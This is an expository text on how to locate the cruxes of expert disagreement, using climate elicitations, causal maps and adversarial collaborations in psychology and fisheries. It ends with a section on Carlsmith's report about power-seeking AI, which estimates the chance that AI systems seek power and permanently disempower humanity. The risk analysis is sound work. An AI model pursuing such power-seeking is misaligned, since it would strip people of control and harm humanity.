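In real studies too, experts' weights usually depend mostly on accuracy. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, used the method with 22 ice-sheet specialists, 13 at a workshop in Washington and nine near London. Accuracy scores on the 16 calibration questions varied over seven orders of magnitude, while information scores varied by at most a factor of three. One calibration question in an earlier study was how much mass Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps gained or lost in 2009–2010. The target questions were about snow accumulation, meltwater runoff and the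 discharge of ice into the sea in Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, for dates from 2050 to 2300.

The weighted experts' median estimate was that the ice sheets would add 51 cm to sea level by 2100 if the world warmed by 5°C by then, with a 90% range of 7 to 178 cm. For 2°C of warming, the median was 26 cm and the range was 3 to 81 cm. These figures come from eight experts, six from the Washington panel and two from the London one, because nobody else reached an accuracy score of 0.01. Bamber and colleagues chose that cutoff so that both workshops were well represented. A higher cutoff produced the best-scoring combination but would have left only two experts.

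The choice of weights can affect the result more than the experts' discussion does. In a trial calculation for 3°C of warming, based on an earlier panel of nine, the median contribution by 2100 was 58 cm with equal weights and 31 cm with Cooke's method, which gave weight to only two of the experts.

Researchers still dispute whether performance weights improve accuracy. They usually test this by calculating the weights from some of the calibration questions and scoring the combined forecast on the rest. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe such a test on 33 professional studies, and Bamber and colleagues, who include Cooke, say that tests of this kind have shown performance weights to be better than equal ones. An earlier comparison by Robert Clemen was less favorable. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports that he found Cooke's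 combinations more informative but less well calibrated. Neither side can check forecasts for 2100, so the dispute is only about accuracy on questions that resemble the calibration questions.

### Combining experts or keeping them apart

Morgan's objection applies whatever weights are used. Sampling experts is unlike sampling voters, because a lone dissenter may be right and everyone else wrong. The chapter for the U.S. Climate Change Science Program therefore advises that when experts disagree, analysts should often work out the consequences of each view separately and see whether the differences would change the decision. A sea-wall planner who is given only the combined figure of 22% doesn't learn that Tomas said 90%, or why.

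A single summary can also hide how much experts differ. Researchers interviewed 24 specialists about aerosols, tiny airborne particles that mostly cool the climate. Thirteen gave a lower bound for the effect clearly below that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that summarizes climate science, and seven gave an upper bound above the panel's.

Morgan and David Keith had found a subtler version of the problem in *Subjective judgments by climate experts* (1995). They interviewed 16 leading US climate scientists and asked each for a full probability distribution of *climate sensitivity*, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. All but one gave broadly similar answers. The scientists differed much more about a closely related quantity, the temperature difference between the poles and the equator. Unlike Ana and Ben, they gave similar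 overall estimates but held partly different views of the climate, which nobody would have noticed from the sensitivity estimates alone.

In the most detailed of these studies, *Expert judgements on the response of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2007), Zickfeld, Levermann and colleagues interviewed 12 leading scientists about the system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. Most interviews lasted five to seven hours. The researchers asked for extreme values before best guesses, because people who start from a best guess tend to give ranges that are too narrow.

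All 12 experts expected the circulation to weaken as greenhouse gases increased, but they disagreed sharply about how likely it was to collapse, which the researchers defined as losing more than 90% of its strength. Each expert was asked how likely it was that a collapse would happen, or become irreversible, by 2100 at various levels of warming. Three experts considered it impossible. At 4°C of warming, three others gave it at least a 40% chance. At 6°C, four gave it at least 50%, including two who gave it 90%.

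This is the gap test from the first section. The scientists all assumed the same amount of warming, but their answers still ranged from 0% to 90%. Their disagreement was about the ocean, so better forecasts of warming would not have resolved it.

The interviews suggest why the experts disagreed. One scientist, whom the paper calls Expert 12, thought that stronger winds would cool the surface water and help it sink, while saltier water from the tropics would offset melting ice. Expert 9 thought recovery and collapse equally likely if carbon dioxide doubled. Most computer models showed a recovery, but Expert 9 thought they represented the Greenland ice sheet and the sinking of water in the far north poorly. A better model of the winds might have changed Expert 12's mind, but Expert 9 would first have needed a reason to trust the models. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) relied on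 simulations when it called a slowdown this century very likely, and someone who read only that summary would not have learned that experts disagreed about how far to trust the models.

Even careful interviews don't always recover people's reasoning. Two experts gave fairly low odds that the circulation would have collapsed by 2100, but much higher odds when the question also counted a collapse that had become irreversible by then. The answers are compatible if a collapse takes decades. But when the researchers asked them to explain, one could not readily reconstruct the reasoning and the other sent no corrections.

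### Comparing causal maps link by link

Zickfeld and colleagues also had the experts rank cards naming the influences they would most want to understand to predict the circulation's response to climate change. Experts 2 and 8 both put fresh water entering the North Atlantic first, Expert 8 in a tie. Yet Expert 2 gave the circulation more than a 25% chance of collapsing by 2100 if carbon dioxide quadrupled, while Expert 8 thought a collapse by then impossible at any level of warming. A ranking of influences doesn't capture the effects people expect those influences to have.

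A *causal map* records both. An interviewer asks each person to explain how a system works and draws the explanation, often called a *mental model*, as boxes joined by arrows from causes to effects. A *fuzzy cognitive map* adds a number to every arrow, from −1 for a strong decrease to 1 for a strong increase. Rosa and Sam's maps of the Atlantic current might contain these links:

| Link | Rosa | Sam |
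|---|---|---|
| Warming → meltwater | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Meltwater → current | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Warming → winds | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Winds → current | 0.7 | 0.1 |

When a map has no feedback loops, an analyst can estimate the effect of warming by multiplying the numbers along each path and adding the results. Rosa's total is 0.8 × −0.7 + 0.6 × 0.7, or −0.14, and Sam's is −0.51. To find the source of the gap, the analyst can replace Sam's numbers with Rosa's one at a time. Changing "warming → winds" alone moves Sam's total only to −0.50. Changing "winds → current" alone moves Sam's total to −0.21 and closes about four-fifths of the gap, so Rosa and Sam should discuss what winds do to the current. Real maps usually contain loops, so a computer recalculates every box repeatedly until the values settle.

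Causal maps connect events with their effects, whereas the argument maps that intelligence analysts draw connect claims with reasons. The numbers on a causal map are not probabilities, and two people may mean different things by 0.7. A map also contains only the causes its author thought of. Two of the scientists in the Atlantic study added influences missing from the researchers' cards for the present-day current, which is a good reason to let people draw their own boxes before comparing their maps.

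Zickfeld and colleagues compared rankings and explanations, not complete maps. Bamber and colleagues came closer to testing a single link when they asked experts why the ice sheets' recent loss of mass had accelerated. For Greenland, 18 of the 22 experts attributed the acceleration largely or entirely to external influences such as warming. For West Antarctica, seven put more weight on external influences, seven put more on natural variability, and eight weighted the two equally. This split is a reasonable place to start looking for the source of a disagreement about the Antarctic ice, although the researchers did not report whether experts' answers predicted their forecasts.

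In a similar study in 2012, experts were significantly less inclined than those in 2018 to attribute Greenland's ice losses to external influences. West Antarctica divided experts in both studies. Although experts agreed more closely about the cause in Greenland by 2018, their uncertainty about future sea level had grown, probably because research had revealed new ways for ice sheets to break up. Few experts changed any answers on the second day of the 2018 workshops, even though they saw provisional forecasts that combined their answers and had a chance to discuss them.

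A follow-up analysis by Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), *Ice sheet and climate processes driving the uncertainty in projections*, traced most of the uncertainty for this century to surface melting in Greenland, particularly how much sunlight the ice reflects, and to the support that floating ice shelves give the West Antarctic ice behind them. This is useful for planning research, but experts can all be uncertain about a process without disagreeing about it. If Rosa and Sam both give winds the same wide range of possible effects, winds make both forecasts more uncertain but don't explain why the forecasts differ.

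Researchers are still developing ways to combine expert opinions. Any estimate of climate sensitivity depends on subjective choices, so Marvel and Webb (2025), in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, offer a framework for combining the judgments of several experts fairly.

### What carries over to AI

Cooke's weights transfer badly to AI catastrophe. It is easy to write calibration questions about AI, such as how well next year's models will score on a programming test, but the target question is whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Bamber and colleagues also extrapolated from recent measurements to the year 2300, but the same physical laws hold in both periods. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program chapter puts less confidence in long-range estimates about technology and society than in those about the physical climate, because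 the relationships that govern technology and society can change.

Weighting forecasts by calibration would also favor the skeptics. Superforecasters would probably do best on short-term calibration questions and receive most of the weight, so the combined estimate of the risk would be low. A concerned AI researcher who doubts that skill on short-term questions carries over to AI catastrophe would think this weighting assumes the skeptics are right.

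It is harder to say whether anyone qualifies as an expert on AI catastrophe. Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* distinguishes topics that specialists know enough about to make informed predictions from topics where they don't. Knowing how language models work may not help much in predicting how governments would respond to a dangerous one. In *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists uncertainty*, Millner, Calel and colleagues question whether a single probability distribution can express what climate scientists know. That doubt is stronger for AI risk, a field with no agreed theory of its subject.

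Morgan's interviewing methods carry over better, because they don't depend on knowing who is right. An interviewer can ask a skeptic how the risk could be ten times higher than their upper bound, and ask a concerned researcher how it could be ten times lower. The interviewer can also have both assume the same thing about an early step in the argument, as Zickfeld and colleagues did with warming. If their forecasts remain far apart when both assume that AI surpasses human abilities by 2040, they can set aside the pace of progress and compare their causal maps of what happens next.

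## Adversarial collaboration in psychology, fisheries and consciousness research

A skilled interviewer can find out where two experts disagree, but settling who is right takes a test that both accept. In an *adversarial collaboration*, the opponents design that test themselves. They agree beforehand on what each result would mean, a neutral third person referees, and everyone publishes the results together.

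An early example is *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists* (1988), by Latham, Erez and Locke. Gary Latham had found that people perform about equally well whether they help to set a goal or are given one. Miriam Erez had found that helping to set a goal made people more committed and improved their work. The two began by systematically reviewing each other's studies, according to *It was science at its best*, a retrospective from SIOP, a society of workplace psychologists. They then designed four experiments, with Edwin Locke as mediator.

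Much of the discrepancy, and so a good part of Latham and Erez's disagreement about participation, came from how experimenters had assigned the goals. Latham's experimenters explained the reasons for a goal and encouraged people to reach it, while Erez's only told people what it was. Assigned goals worked about as well as jointly chosen ones when they came with an explanation.

### Kahneman's protocol

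The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named the method. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, presented the method as new. Locke then told them about the 1988 study, and they apologized in an *Erratum* later that year. They suggested roughly the following procedure.

1. Instead of writing a critique, a scientist proposes joint research to the opponent. If they are far apart, they ask a colleague whom both trust to act as *arbiter*.
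2. They agree on a first study. Each side names results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and says how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter writes this down.
3. They accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. Each side may propose one more experiment after seeing the results.
4. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with one side if the other stops cooperating.
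5. They write one article, with separate discussions of a fixed length if they still disagree.

Step two asks for conditional forecasts, and the arbiter's notes let anyone check later whether people changed their views as they said they would. Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark, who have promoted the method in recent years, add an earlier step in which each side states the other's view to the other's satisfaction. This guards against a habit Kahneman describes in his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*. He says critics commonly caricature a position, refute the weakest argument in the caricature and declare the whole position destroyed.

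Kahneman had found that people who agree on a test in advance may still not accept that the result counts against them. He and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment, and she would agree that a certain result would contradict her theory. When that result came in, she would find within minutes a plausible reason why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when she designed a test of his view.

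People normally reason forward from a theory to its consequences, so they struggle to think of the extra assumption that would rescue the theory from a result they don't expect. Once they know the result, they can work backward to that assumption quite easily, an advantage Kahneman called the "15 IQ point benefit". People can therefore be wrong about what would change their minds even when they are sincere.

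### Linda the bank teller

The 2001 paper concerned a famous puzzle. Linda is 31, bright and outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller:

P(bank teller and feminist) ≤ P(bank teller).

Kahneman and Amos Tversky thought people made the mistake because they judged by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller. Other psychologists thought the mistake would disappear if researchers asked how many of 100 people like Linda fit each description. It sometimes persisted, which Ralph Hertwig attributed to the word "and". The word can combine two groups, as when a host invites "friends and colleagues", so some participants might have counted everyone who was a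 bank teller or a feminist.

Hertwig proposed the wording "bank tellers and are feminists", which is hard to read that way. He predicted the mistake would vanish, while Kahneman predicted it would remain. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Different people judged each description, and some also judged unrelated ones, such as "high school teachers". The table gives the average estimates out of 100.

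| Unrelated descriptions | Bank tellers | Bank tellers and feminists | Bank tellers and are feminists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first experiment. Hertwig then removed the unrelated description in his extra experiment, and his prediction held. Kahneman added several unrelated descriptions in his, and the mistake returned. None of the three had foreseen this pattern. Hertwig and Kahneman both concluded that an unrelated description leads people to make comparisons, which makes the mistake more likely.

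Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed about whether the ambiguity of "and" explained the mistake. Kahneman thought the first and third experiments had conclusively refuted that explanation. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity mattered less in those two but thought it explained the second well. The collaboration did find a condition that neither side's theory had included, and each man conceded a little. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated the work in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the mistake again with Linda but no support for the ambiguity explanation, according to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a database of replications. A second story from the original study, about a man called James, did not produce the mistake in the replication.

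### Expert intuition, and income and happiness

Kahneman's most satisfying collaboration, with Gary Klein, involved no new experiment. Klein had come to admire expert intuition by studying fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. Kahneman had come to distrust it early in his career, when he interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure of his judgments even though the statistics showed that they predicted almost nothing.

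Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), found that they agreed on most questions and had seemed to disagree because they studied different kinds of expert. Intuition deserves trust when a person works in an environment with reliable cues and has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Firefighters and nurses often meet these conditions, but stock pickers and long-term political forecasters don't. By that standard, neither a skeptic's nor a concerned researcher's gut feeling about AI in 2100 deserves much trust.

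Kahneman and Klein's paper took six or seven years, and both men's colleagues objected to the project. Neither man's general attitude changed much. Klein still recoiled at the word "bias", and Kahneman still enjoyed seeing overconfident experts fail.

A later dispute reached a clearer resolution. Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then leveled off. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had prompted people by smartphone to rate how they felt at that moment, found no leveling off. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalyzed Killingsworth's data with Mellers's help. Their 2023 paper, *Income and emotional well-being*, found that happiness leveled off at around $100,000 among roughly the least happy fifth of people and kept rising with income among everyone else.

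The 2010 study used yes-or-no questions about the previous day. Most people gave the happy answers, so the answers separated miserable people from contented ones but not contented people from very happy ones. Kahneman and Deaton had in effect measured unhappiness. Killingsworth had a finer scale but had looked only at the average, which hid the unhappy group. Both sides accepted this explanation, and they needed only data one of them already had.

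### The fisheries dispute

The marine ecologist Boris Worm warned in November 2006 that all fish and seafood species were "projected to collapse within my lifetime — by 2048" if the long-term trend continued (Mongabay, *All stocks of wild seafood species to collapse by 2048*, 2006). The projection came from *Impacts of Biodiversity Loss on Ocean Ecosystem Services*, a paper in *Science* by Worm, Barbier and colleagues. Ray Hilborn, a fisheries scientist, called it "alarmist and unfounded" (University of Washington, *Scientists compile most comprehensive look at fish stocks*, 2009).

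Worm's group had relied on catch records. They counted a stock, meaning a fish population that managers treat as a unit, as collapsed when its yearly catch fell below 10% of the highest on record. A letter to *Science*, *Biodiversity Loss in the Ocean* (2007), objected that catch is rarely a good measure of how many fish there are. The problem is clear from the relation

catch = exploitation rate × biomass,

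where biomass is the total weight of available fish and the exploitation rate is the share that boats take each year. Suppose boats once took half of a 200,000-ton stock, or 100,000 tons, and now land only 8,000 tons. The stock may have shrunk to 16,000 tons while boats still take half. Or there may be as many fish as before, with regulators allowing boats to take only 4%. Under the 2006 definition, the stock has collapsed in both cases.

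Worm told The Coast, a Halifax newspaper, that he and Hilborn debated live on the radio and noticed that they agreed about more than they had thought. Both wanted to end overfishing. They recruited 19 other scientists from both camps and spent two years pooling catch records, research surveys and *stock assessments*, which estimate how many fish a stock contains. In Pacific Standard's *Can this fishery be saved?*, Hilborn described the result as the first attempt at a global synthesis of abundance and exploitation rates.

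In *Rebuilding Global Fisheries*, Worm, Hilborn and colleagues (2009) defined a collapsed stock as one whose biomass was below 10% of what it would be without fishing. By this measure, 14% of assessed stocks had collapsed by 2007, and the share was still rising. Of 166 stocks with suitable estimates, 63% were below the biomass that supports the largest sustainable catch. A little under half of those had exploitation rates low enough for them to recover. The exploitation rate had recently fallen in five of ten well-studied ecosystems.

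The crux was whether a falling catch shows that the fish are disappearing. Hilborn later told Saving Seafood, a fishing industry news service, that Worm's group had assumed it did "and that simply wasn't true". This is only Hilborn's account, and the joint paper doesn't explain what had divided its authors. But the 2007 letter had already made the same objection, and the joint paper dropped the catch-based definition of collapse. Once the two camps had estimates of fish abundance, they could agree on the figures.

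Both men shifted their positions. Dalhousie University's *Détente on the ocean leads to new hope for fisheries* (2009) reports that Worm had renewed hope that people could curb overfishing. Hilborn put his name to the finding that most assessed stocks needed rebuilding. According to NCEAS's *Finding common ground marine conservation and management*, the group produced further papers for several years, and Worm and Hilborn briefed congressional staff together.

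The difference in values between fisheries managers and conservationists mattered less than it might have. Managers traditionally aim for the largest sustainable catch, while conservationists want to keep vulnerable species from collapsing. In a model of Georges Bank, off New England, any exploitation rate between 25% and 60% gave at least 90% of the maximum catch. Almost half the species collapsed at 60%, but far fewer did at 25%. Both camps could therefore favor lighter fishing without agreeing on which goal was more important.

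The agreement covered only part of the ocean. Most assessments came from closely managed fisheries in rich countries, and the ecosystems in the study provided less than a quarter of the world's catch. Elsewhere, nobody had the kind of abundance data that had settled the argument. People also summarize the joint paper differently. According to Saving Seafood, it showed that abundance was stable on average, but the paper reports an 11% decline in the total biomass of assessed stocks since 1977 and a 32% decline across the research surveys.

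### Two theories of consciousness

The largest collaborations so far concern consciousness. The Templeton Foundation set aside $20 million for five of them, in which neutral laboratories collect the data and theorists commit to taking unwelcome results seriously. Before any results were out, Kahneman predicted that the theorists would go back on this commitment in good faith, by finding clever ways to explain unwelcome results away.

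The first major test appeared in *Nature* in April 2025 and compared two theories. According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with help from the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. *Integrated information theory* identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal integration, which its proponents expect to find mainly toward the back. The Cogitate Consortium showed 256 people images for up to a second and a half and recorded their brain activity in three ways.

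Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image appeared and another when it vanished. The second burst was mostly missing, and the prefrontal cortex carried only some of the details that people consciously saw. Integrated information theorists had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized for as long as the image was visible. The researchers found lasting activity there but not the lasting synchronization.

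Neither camp gave up its theory. Each theory's proponents emphasized the predictions that had succeeded and attributed the failures largely to limits of the experiment. Relations in the wider field meanwhile worsened. After the preliminary results came out in 2023, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience and complaining about favorable media coverage.

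The theorists had agreed in advance that these predictions were fair tests, so the procedure worked as planned. But a prediction is not a crux for someone who can abandon it and keep the theory. For example, a workspace theorist can decide that the brain need not react when an image disappears and still believe the rest of the theory.

### Political rigidity, and help from AI

Tetlock's circle has applied the method to another old argument, whether conservatives are more rigid thinkers than liberals. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) brought together psychologists who thought conservatives were more rigid, others who thought the two sides were about the same, and others who expected the most rigidity at both extremes.

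They first listed 44 ways in which researchers had measured rigidity. The only one everybody accepted was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. Much of the earlier literature had therefore used measures that at least one camp thought flawed. The team then asked 6,181 Americans in two studies to rate the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, showed them supporting evidence and had them rate the statements again. Half of the statements favored the left and half the right. A moderator who had never first-authored work supporting any of the three positions analyzed the data.

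In the first study, liberals moved an average of 20.4 points toward the evidence and conservatives 17.7. In the second, liberals moved 14.7 points and conservatives 12.8. People with more extreme views also moved slightly less than moderates. The whole team agreed on the size and direction of these effects but still expected readers from different camps to claim support for their own theories, since some psychologists consider a small difference meaningful and others consider it negligible.

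The team had deliberately not decided in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter. This may have made it easier for the members to work together, but it left out the part of Kahneman's protocol in which participants say what would change their minds. The project replaced a dispute about facts with a smaller dispute about which facts are important.

Designing such studies takes a lot of discussion, and AI may be able to do some of the preparation. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues worked on a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. Large language models extracted the two camps' competing claims, organized them and drafted experiments. The researchers used the output to identify the central disagreements, then refined the designs and ran two experiments. Participants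 overestimated the share of minority faces, and did so more when the faces belonged to a group that was also a minority in their own community.

The two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged after they saw the results. The study had no comparison group without AI, so the experiments alone may explain the convergence. The researchers suggest that an AI system can also make the process seem fairer because it has no stake in the outcome. That advantage depends on both sides trusting the system, which would be harder to achieve in a dispute about the dangers of AI.

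### What the successes share and which failures are missing

The disputes over goals, happiness and fisheries were all suited to adversarial collaboration. Researchers could run a decisive test within a few years, both sides trusted the same data, and only two camps had to agree on what the data meant. These advantages are evidently not enough, because the consciousness project had them too and still changed few minds. No such test can settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, so the 2023 project with AI skeptics and concerned experts had to rely on forecasts.

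In many of these collaborations, the two sides also discovered that each was right under different conditions. Klein could be right about firefighters and Kahneman about stock pickers. People who disagree about a single event have less room for this kind of settlement, because the event will either happen or not.

The published record probably makes adversarial collaboration look more successful than it is. Calvin Isch, Tetlock and Clark contacted 87 scholars from 18 projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. Twenty-nine scholars from 13 projects replied, and 27 of them would do it again. The researchers had identified only one abandoned project, and nobody from it replied. The replies are also self-reports. No respondent thought the results had favored the other side's theory over their own, and five complained that their opponent had not changed their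 views enough. The share of respondents who reported a shift in beliefs, 34%, probably overstates how often the method changes minds, because failed projects are missing.

Some proposed collaborations never start, and scientists who suspect that their theory is weak have good reason to decline them. Kahneman once proposed an adversarial collaboration to two friends who had written an aggressive comment on one of his papers. They turned him down, and one of them said a controversy would be more interesting. They agreed to write a joint piece only after he warned them that trading biting comments would hurt everyone's reputation.

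## First attempts on AI: dialogues, premise lists and argument maps, 2016–2022

Skeptics and concerned researchers had no experiment they could run together on AI catastrophe, so they started with simpler methods: structured conversations, diagrams of the debate, and lists of premises with a probability for each. Much of this work appeared on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked websites whose members mostly take the risk seriously.

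### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a California nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a conversation technique called *double crux*. If Ana and Ben disagree, a double crux is a question to which one answer would bring Ana over to Ben's view and the other would bring Ben over to Ana's. The conversation has five steps.

1. *Find a disagreement.* Ben thinks AI is an urgent danger and Ana doesn't.
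2. *Make it concrete.* They replace "urgent danger" with a claim that both understand in the same way, that there is at least a 10% chance of people permanently losing control of an AI system by 2100. Ben accepts the claim and Ana rejects it.
3. *Look for a double crux.* Each privately lists what their answer depends on. Ana writes that small accidents will teach developers to fix faults before a large one happens. Ben writes that the first serious accident will come too late to learn from. Both answers depend on whether developers will get a warning that is small enough to survive and alarming enough to act on.
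4. *Check it.* Each imagines being wrong. Ben pictures a decade of minor accidents and competent repairs, and asks himself whether he would really stop worrying. If not, they go back to step three.
5. *Repeat.* They treat the question about warnings as a new disagreement and look for what it depends on.

CFAR published a formal explanation of double crux in 2016 and compared the method to a folk recipe because its details were still changing. The fourth step is probably the weakest. It asks people to predict their own changes of mind, which Kahneman and Treisman did badly even though both were sincere.

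CFAR's case for the technique rested on experience. Duncan Sabien's *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, labels its material "preliminary/tentative". In *How much will you bet that there aren’t better strategies*, a LessWrong exchange, a defender of the technique cites personal experience and CFAR's. One reader of the forum version of *Double Crux* suspected that the crux itself does little, and that the technique works mainly by giving people something to do other than try to win. A trial could test this by having some pairs spend an hour looking for cruxes and others spend an hour discussing the question carefully. Workshop participants' satisfaction can't settle it, because they might be satisfied whether or not the crux matters.

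### A map of the technical debate

In their 2019 post *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah diagrammed disagreements across the whole field. The boxes in the diagram show controversial hypotheses, such as whether advanced AI will pursue goals as an agent or remain a collection of separate services, and whether its abilities will jump suddenly. Lines connect each hypothesis to others, and to the problems and proposed solutions that depend on it. Cottier and Shah hoped that researchers would use the diagram to locate their disagreements and discuss them more productively.

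The mapmakers left out premises that AI safety researchers mostly accept, such as the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. This kept the diagram readable for people in the field, but an outside skeptic might reject one of those premises, and then the diagram wouldn't contain the crux of the disagreement. The diagram also concentrated on technical questions. One reader wanted to add the question of whether AI researchers will be cautious and competent by default, and one of the mapmakers attributed the narrow scope partly to personal interests. Like an ordinary argument map, the diagram had no probabilities.

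### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, supplied numbers in a 2021 report called *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* He was concerned with AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. The systems would also make plans in pursuit of objectives and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith split the path from building such systems to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, and estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

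0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%.

Open Philanthropy asked others to review the report and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* lists 12 reviewers, whose estimates of the total probability run from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, each gave a complete set of probabilities, and their totals are very different.

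| Premise | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Kokotajlo ÷ Garfinkel | Logarithm of ratio | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 30% | 77% | 2.57 | 0.41 | 20% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% | 1.13 | 0.05 | 3% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 15% | 75% | 5.00 | 0.70 | 34% |
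| Some seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 90% | 1.80 | 0.26 | 13% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 30% | 95% | 3.17 | 0.50 | 25% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 98% | 1.31 | 0.12 | 6% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **0.4%** | **43.5%** | **108** | **2.03** | **100%** |

Kokotajlo's product is about 108 times Garfinkel's, which is also what the six ratios multiply to. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the six base-10 logarithms add up to 2.03, apart from rounding. Dividing each logarithm by 2.03 gives that premise's share of the gap.

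The gap between Garfinkel's and Kokotajlo's totals is clearer as a ratio than in percentage points. If Garfinkel adopted Kokotajlo's 75% for the third premise, his total would rise from 0.4% to 2.0%, less than two points. If Kokotajlo adopted Garfinkel's 15%, his total would fall from 43.5% to 8.7%, almost 35 points. Measured as a ratio, both changes close the same share of the gap, because each multiplies or divides a total by five.

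The largest part of the gap between Garfinkel and Kokotajlo concerns how hard it is to build a safe system. Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to select for AI that doesn't seek power, and he doubted the standard argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. Kokotajlo expected safety to be difficult. The next largest part concerns whether people would stop an AI that had already done enormous damage. Kokotajlo was pessimistic about society's response and saw many ways people might never get a suitable warning. Timing accounts for only a fifth of the gap, although Kokotajlo's median date for such systems becoming possible was 2030 and Garfinkel expected a much longer wait.

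No single premise does very well on the gap test from the first section. Even if Garfinkel and Kokotajlo agreed about the difficulty of safety, their totals would still differ by a factor of more than 20.

The same calculation gives a different result for David Thorstad, a philosopher who put the total at 0.00002%. He thought such systems 75% likely to be possible by 2070, almost the same as Kokotajlo. But he gave the third premise 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%, and these two account for about 82% of the gap between them. News about the pace of AI progress should do very little to narrow that gap.

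Two people can also reach the same total for opposite reasons. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both arrived at 2%. Wallace gave such systems only a 10% chance of being possible by 2070, but if people built and used unsafe ones, he saw a 95% chance that some would do a trillion dollars of damage. The engineer gave 90% and 10% for the same two premises. Anyone who compared only their totals would have thought they agreed, as with the climate scientists whom Morgan and Keith interviewed.

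### Whether a long list lowers the answer

Kokotajlo's actual estimate was 65%, above the 43.5% his premises imply, for reasons he connected with the *multiple-stage fallacy* (*Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*). Garfinkel was surprised that his numbers implied only 0.4%. He would have guessed a couple of percent, and he thought the format might have biased the result downward.

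Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and put the risk above 77%, explained the supposed fallacy in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each premise a probability of something like 50%. With six premises, the probabilities multiply to 1 in 64 (about 1.6%), and with three, to 1 in 8 (12.5%), so the answer depends largely on how many premises someone divides the argument into. Carlsmith's 5% estimate falls between the two.

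People can avoid this error if they raise the later probabilities enough. Suppose that developers have released unsafe systems and the systems have done a trillion dollars of damage. Some common cause, such as general incompetence, is probably behind these failures, and it makes the next failure more likely too. Someone who considers each premise in isolation will miss this. When Soares tried the exercise himself, his numbers for a three-premise version of the argument multiplied to 77%, and his quick numbers for the six-premise version multiplied to 69%. He had expected the second figure to be lower, so his attempt illustrates the problem more than it tests it.

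Soares also showed that the same trick works in reverse. Suppose humanity can survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers work on safety seriously and competently. Someone who gives these conditions 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival, and therefore a 77.5% chance of disaster.

Carlsmith replied that some arguments do have many parts. For example, multiplying probabilities is the right way to estimate the chance that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He thought an argument should be divided where it naturally divides, with any common cause made a premise of its own. He considered at least three claims clearly separate: advanced AI will arrive by 2070, making it safe is a real problem, and people will fail to solve that problem and die as a result. He also pointed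 out that humanity might survive without meeting all three of Soares's conditions. But he had some sympathy for the point about common causes, and was considering a higher probability for the fifth premise, because a world in which AI has done a trillion dollars of damage may already be close to one in which it takes over. A year after the report, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, according to the summary *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*.

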